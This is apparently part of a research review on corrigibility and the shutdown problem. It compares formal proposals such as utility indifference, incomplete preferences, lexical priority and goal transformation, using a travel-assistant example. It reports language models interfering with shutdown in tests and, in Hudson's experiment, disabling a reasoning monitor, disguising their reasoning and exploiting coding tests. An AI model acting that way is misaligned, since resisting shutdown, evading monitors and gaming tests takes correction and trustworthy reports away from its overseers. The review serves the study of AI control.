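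A "can't choose" button would also combine several kinds of answer. The user might press it because two responses are equally good, because they are too close for her to tell apart, or because each is better in a different respect. Benavoli and colleagues model the last two separately. Asking her again after a modest improvement to one response could help the learner identify a real conflict between her values, because the improvement would settle a tie or a close call but might not settle a conflict. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose ways of measuring how incomplete a person's preferences are, with incentives to report them truthfully.

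Benavoli and colleagues show in a small simulation that a learner can recover two utility functions from choices that leave some options unranked. They described each option by a single number and gave a simulated human two hidden utility functions. Offered options 2.8 and 6.8, the simulated human kept only 6.8, which scored higher under both functions. Offered 5.2 and 6.8, it kept both, because each scored higher under one function. The learner assumed that there were two utility functions and started with a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth curves) for each. After 100 choices among 60 options, its estimates matched the hidden functions up to an order-preserving transformation, since any such transformation would have fitted the choices equally well.

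That exception matters for the choice between maximality and E-admissibility. An agent that knows only how each utility orders the individual policies can apply maximality to them, but to apply E-admissibility it must also know the sizes of the differences in utility. If the ordinary train's return under R_cheap were 4 instead of 6, neither reward function would order the four policies differently, but the train would no longer be best for any credence. To learn the sizes, the assistant would have to see the user choose between gambles.

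## Can a coherent agent accept shutdown and correction?

An agent that defers only because it expects to learn something has no reason to defer once it has nothing left to learn, but its designers may still want it to accept correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist. Such a system tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, it tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

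Most of the formal work concerns an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases the requirements of Soares and colleagues for this case:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
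- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- As long as nobody presses the button, it pursues its ordinary goal.

An agent will press its own shutdown button if shutting down raises its utility, and will try to keep others from pressing it if shutting down lowers its utility. Soares and colleagues analysed several utility functions meant to avoid both problems. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2014), they could not show that any of these functions met every requirement.

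Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that, in tests, some recent language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, although clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this behaviour. A follow-up, *ShutdownMod* (2026), aims to turn any trajectory (the record of an agent's states and actions) into a shutdown test.

### Why a useful agent cares about its button

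In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can interfere with their shutdown button. In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Its action affects only the probability of shutdown. The agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers to keep running, and try to cause shutdown if it prefers to shut down.

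The travel assistant illustrates both cases. It expected a return of 7.8 if it stayed and read the user's old messages, and 6.35 if she dismissed it and booked for herself. Suppose there is an even chance that she will dismiss it. If hiding the button would cut that chance to one in ten, doing so would raise the assistant's expected return by 0.58 points. If it couldn't read the messages, it would expect only 4.5 from staying, so it would try to get itself dismissed.

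The First Theorem uses transitivity and two consequences of the independence axiom. The agent is indifferent to shifting probability between equally good prospects, and it prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects. The theorem uses neither completeness nor continuity, but it has three conditions that are not among the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The agent must rank two prospects the same way whatever other options are available, which Thornley calls option set independence. It must also think at least one step ahead, and not care whether it tried to manipulate the button if the results are the same.

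Designers could try to violate the last condition by training the agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts this would provide much assurance. An agent trained not to block a person's path to the button may learn to avoid only that, and later build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Even a general aversion to manipulating the button might be too weak to stop the agent if it finds an unusually good opportunity after training.

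Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on would go badly. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it defied a request, so it will violate the condition about manipulation without any special training. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops the food when told to.

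This reply assumes the agent already cares somewhat about what people want. Thorstad is right that imperfect alignment doesn't imply that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. But designers want the button partly as insurance in case they fail to make the agent care, and his reply offers no protection if that happens.

The Second Theorem explains why a useful agent will usually have a preference about its shutdown button. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, among histories of the same length, prefers those with more facts. A history can be short, ending in early shutdown, or long, and the agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. That makes 36 pairs of one short and one long history. If the agent is indifferent between a short history with three facts and a long one with three, it must prefer the long one with four facts to the short one with three. It can therefore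 be indifferent between each short history and at most one long history, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. The proof uses completeness, transitivity and option set independence. By completeness, any lack of preference is indifference. By transitivity, an agent that is indifferent between two histories must prefer anything better than one of them to the other.

The Third Theorem uses the same three conditions. It also assumes that only the agent's utility at each step and the time of shutdown matter, and that the agent is patient enough to give up some utility now for more later. Such an agent will sometimes sacrifice utility to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. For example, suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that it doesn't mind whether it shuts down at once or after a step with no discoveries. It will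 then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, but an agent with no patience would be of little use.

### No single utility function suits every correction

A similar conflict arises when people want to redirect an agent instead of shutting it down. Suppose the user can override the travel assistant just before it books and choose any ticket, but the assistant can block her. If its utility depends only on the ticket, it will accept her choice of the ordinary train only if no other ticket has a higher utility. To accept every override, it would have to assign all the tickets the same utility, which would make it useless for choosing among them.

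The utility function could also depend on whether the user overrode the assistant. Every overridden booking must then be worth exactly as much as the assistant's own best booking, the night coach, which averages 4.5. The assistant would block the override if the overridden booking were worth less, and would provoke an override the user never intended if it were worth more.

This balance fails when the list of tickets changes. If the coach sells out, the assistant's best remaining booking is the ordinary train, worth 4.35, and it would give up to 0.15 points to provoke an override. If a better ticket appears, it will block overrides instead. No single utility function over final bookings can maintain the balance for every list unless it values all tickets equally.

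Like Thornley's Second Theorem, this argument assumes completeness, transitivity and option set independence. Without completeness, the assistant could leave overridden bookings unranked against its own, and without option set independence, the value of overridden bookings could depend on which options were available. The assistant could also avoid the argument's conclusion if its utility function took into account attempts to block or provoke an override, but its designers would then again have to define every such attempt.

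Some researchers use counting arguments to predict how trained agents will behave. If an agent's ranking of n tickets is random, the chance that the user's choice is also its favourite is 1/n. Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations, assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the reward functions that fit it. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible because trained systems generalise. For example, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake. The counting argument gives no reason to expect corrigibility by default, but it can't be used to predict what a particular training method will produce.

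### Compensating the agent for the change

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal. It maximises one utility function before the change and another afterwards, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Designers achieve this by adding a term that offsets whatever the agent would otherwise lose or gain from the change. In the dismissal example, the assistant would receive 1.45 points on dismissal, so it would expect 7.8 either way.

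The compensation has to change with the available options, which Thornley classes as a violation of option set independence. If the assistant can't read the messages, its compensated value for dismissal is 4.5 while the night coach is on sale and 4.35 after it sells out. It therefore ranks dismissal above the ordinary train in the first case and equal to it in the second.

The main drawback is that an indifferent agent has no reason to protect the process that corrects it. It gains nothing by repairing a broken button and, like Carey's compensated robot, will remove the button if that brings even a slight benefit.

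The same happens with learning. A change-averse assistant judges its future bookings by its present credences, so it would give up 0.66 points to avoid asking the user what she cares about. Compensating it with 0.66 points removes the aversion, but it still won't ask if asking loses it any further points. An assistant that values what it can learn would give up to 3.3 points to ask. Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent agent, like the compensated assistant, doesn't resist learning but doesn't seek it either, and suggests using it as a template for agents that do.

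Indifference doesn't guarantee a complete shutdown either. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes between an agent deciding to obey and the whole system shutting down, including any subagents. An indifferent agent could obey but leave its subagents running. Nayebi similarly criticizes indifference for not ensuring that an agent is honest or that its successors obey.

### Leaving histories of different length unranked

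Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. The agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It may prefer a long history with five facts to a long one with four, but it never ranks a long history against a short one. Adding a fact therefore never makes a history better than one of a different length. The Second Theorem's argument then fails, and the First Theorem gives the agent no reason to influence its button.

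*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) also relies on completeness in arguing that even benevolent agents can have an incentive to weaken human control. It considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in human oversight. If that goal is human welfare, killing everyone would defeat it, but quietly managing the few people who can override the agent might not. Clark assumes all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and accepts that the argument does not cover agents with the preferences Thornley proposes.

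Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026. They used two measures, which they called Neutrality and Usefulness:

Neutrality(π) = −Σ P(l | π) × log₂ P(l | π),

Usefulness(π) = Σ P(l | π) × (expected coins at length l under π) / (most coins expected at length l).

Here P(l | π) is the probability that policy π leads to a history of length l. Neutrality is highest when every available length is equally likely. Usefulness compares the agent's performance at each length only with the best possible performance at that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures in grid worlds where they collected coins and could step on a button to extend the game.

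An agent can score highly on these measures and still perform poorly. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or extend the game and collect two. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two coins. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5, but still has the highest possible Usefulness. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5. Thorstad argues that an agent should often prefer longer histories because it can do more good in them. The loss occurs only when the agent can affect how long it runs, which is also when designers most want it to be neutral.

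*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) also criticises the possible loss of performance, and adds that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. The agent compares long histories only with other long histories, so it ignores how unlikely they are. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the user's dismissal message gets lost. The assistant has no preference for the message getting lost, but might still prepare for that case as carefully as if it were certain.

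### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot can't be both useful and willing to shut down if its preference about shutdown depends on neither its preferences about the task nor what the user has said. They therefore make the robot prefer shutting down if the user says "shut down" and carrying on if she says "don't shut down". They also give obedience lexical priority over the task, so the robot compares options by obedience first and uses the task only to break ties.

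Lexical priority violates continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, because no improvement in the task can make up for any loss of obedience. But Thornley's theorems don't use continuity, so giving it up is not enough to avoid their conclusions. The robot avoids the First Theorem's conclusion because it is averse to evading instructions. Lexical priority makes this aversion too strong for any opportunity to outweigh, but the robot may still have learned too narrow an idea of what counts as evasion.

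Lexical priority also lets tiny differences in probability outweigh everything else. If the travel assistant thinks that booking the express train makes it one billionth less likely to miss a shutdown message than booking any other ticket, it will book the express train, however good the other tickets are. Real options will rarely carry exactly the same risk of missing a message, so how well they serve the task may never affect the choice. Designers could tell the assistant to ignore differences below some threshold, but many small risks could then add up to a large one.

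Nayebi combines five separate measures, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In a one-round version of the off-switch game, the agent's total utility is a weighted sum of the five:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, an optimal agent always waits for the human's decision when it can, keeps the off switch accessible and tells the truth. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. The first, U₁, is 1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts or shuts itself down. Suppose the task utility lies between −10 and 10 and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting then adds 86 points through U₁, while truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task together can offset at most 85.

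Nayebi calls this utility lexicographic, but its weights are finite, so it satisfies continuity. This avoids the problem of tiny probabilities but allows some trade-offs. In a more complicated setting where no option leaves the switch perfectly safe, an agent with these weights might accept a 1% greater chance of losing access to it to gain a quarter of a point on the task.

Always waiting can also reduce performance, by an amount that depends on how much the agent can communicate to the user. In the earlier example of an assistant with code to delete files, always asking earned 1 on average, while the best policy earned 1.75 by sometimes running the code without asking. The loss disappears if the assistant can tell the user which version the code was written for, because she can then make every decision correctly and the average rises to 2.

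Nayebi also proves that no single stream of rewards can satisfy all five requirements listed above in every environment where shutdown yields no reward, tampering with the reward yields more than twice the best ordinary reward, and some catastrophes yield a positive reward. The proof assumes that the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards, which is a stronger assumption than Thornley's theorems require. Nayebi's five measures also add up to one number for each history, so the improvement comes from what that number includes rather than from having several measures.

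### Rewriting the goal

Hudson transforms an existing goal so that an agent gains nothing by resisting updates. The transformation has three steps. Designers first let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend resources on preventing one. They then reward each action according to what it would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, even if it actually accepts them. Finally, they add a small bonus δ for accepting. The new reward for action a in state s is

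R(s, a) = Q(s, a with updates refused) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

where Q is the return the agent expects under the original goal after taking action a.

Suppose the travel assistant can either carry on with its work or first disable the dismissal button, which loses it half a point. As before, there is a 50% chance that the user will try to dismiss it.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
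|---|---|---|
| Carry on and refuse dismissal | **7.8** | 7.8 |
| Carry on and accept dismissal | 7.08 | **7.8 + δ** |
| Disable the button, then carry on | 7.3 | at most 7.3 + δ |

The agent must also be myopic, meaning it maximises only the reward for its present action. Otherwise it would have a reason to protect its goal to earn future rewards. Thornley expects agents without patience to be nearly useless, but the reward for each action here already includes a forecast of the action's later effects, so the agent can still carry out long plans.

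Hudson proves that, until the first update request, the agent can achieve its original goal as well as an agent that pursues only that goal. The proof covers any goal that doesn't include its own preservation, and assumes that people treat the two agents alike. An extension penalises the agent for building successors that resist updates, but it requires a list of the actions that would build such successors.

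The weakness of this method is that the agent plans as if nobody will interrupt it. For example, the assistant might cancel the user's train ticket, expecting to book a flight a minute later. If she dismisses it before then, she has no ticket. The agent also has no reason to tell her about a fault that an update would fix. Hudson would rely on the agent's original goal to address both problems, but designers want updates partly because that goal may be wrong. Hudson also warns that an agent could cause damage before anyone requests an update, or prevent updates as an unintended side effect.

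In one of Hudson's grid worlds, an agent had to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but accept an authorised one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while agents trained by the other methods almost never did. In a second grid world, large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation.

Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on 92% of the tasks, which the original goal encouraged. Hudson changed only the prompt,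 so the result shows that the models followed a description of the goal, but not that training would make them adopt it.

### How the four compare

None of the four methods needs reward uncertainty. An assistant that is certain the user cares only about speed could use any of them, but the off-switch argument gives it no reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues do want the robot to be uncertain about the user's preferences, but for a different purpose, so that it leaves decisions about the task to her.

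| Method | Main condition it gives up | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Option set independence | Theoretical analysis |
| Preferences only between histories of the same length | Completeness | Theory and trained agents in grid worlds |
| Lexical priority | Continuity | Theoretical analysis |
| Nayebi's weighted version | Indifference to manipulating the button | Proofs for versions of the off-switch game |
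| Corrigibility transformation | Patience about future reward | Proofs, grid worlds and prompted language models |

Lexical priority and the corrigibility transformation both make the agent care directly whether it obeys or accepts an update, so they also give up indifference to manipulation. Leaving histories of different length unranked and giving shutdown lexical priority each violate one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The other methods can satisfy all four, although an indifferent agent's ranking may change when the list of options changes. In the corrigibility transformation, the axioms apply to the agent's present reward, not to its original goal.

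The methods can also be combined with reward uncertainty, but this may weaken the agent's reason to learn. If an averaging agent treats the user's answer as evidence about a fixed goal, it will ask whenever the answer is worth more than the effort of asking. If the answer instead updates the goal itself, an indifferent agent gains nothing from hearing it, and an agent with a transformed goal plans as if it will refuse the update. Designers would therefore have to decide which of the user's messages count as evidence and which count as updates.
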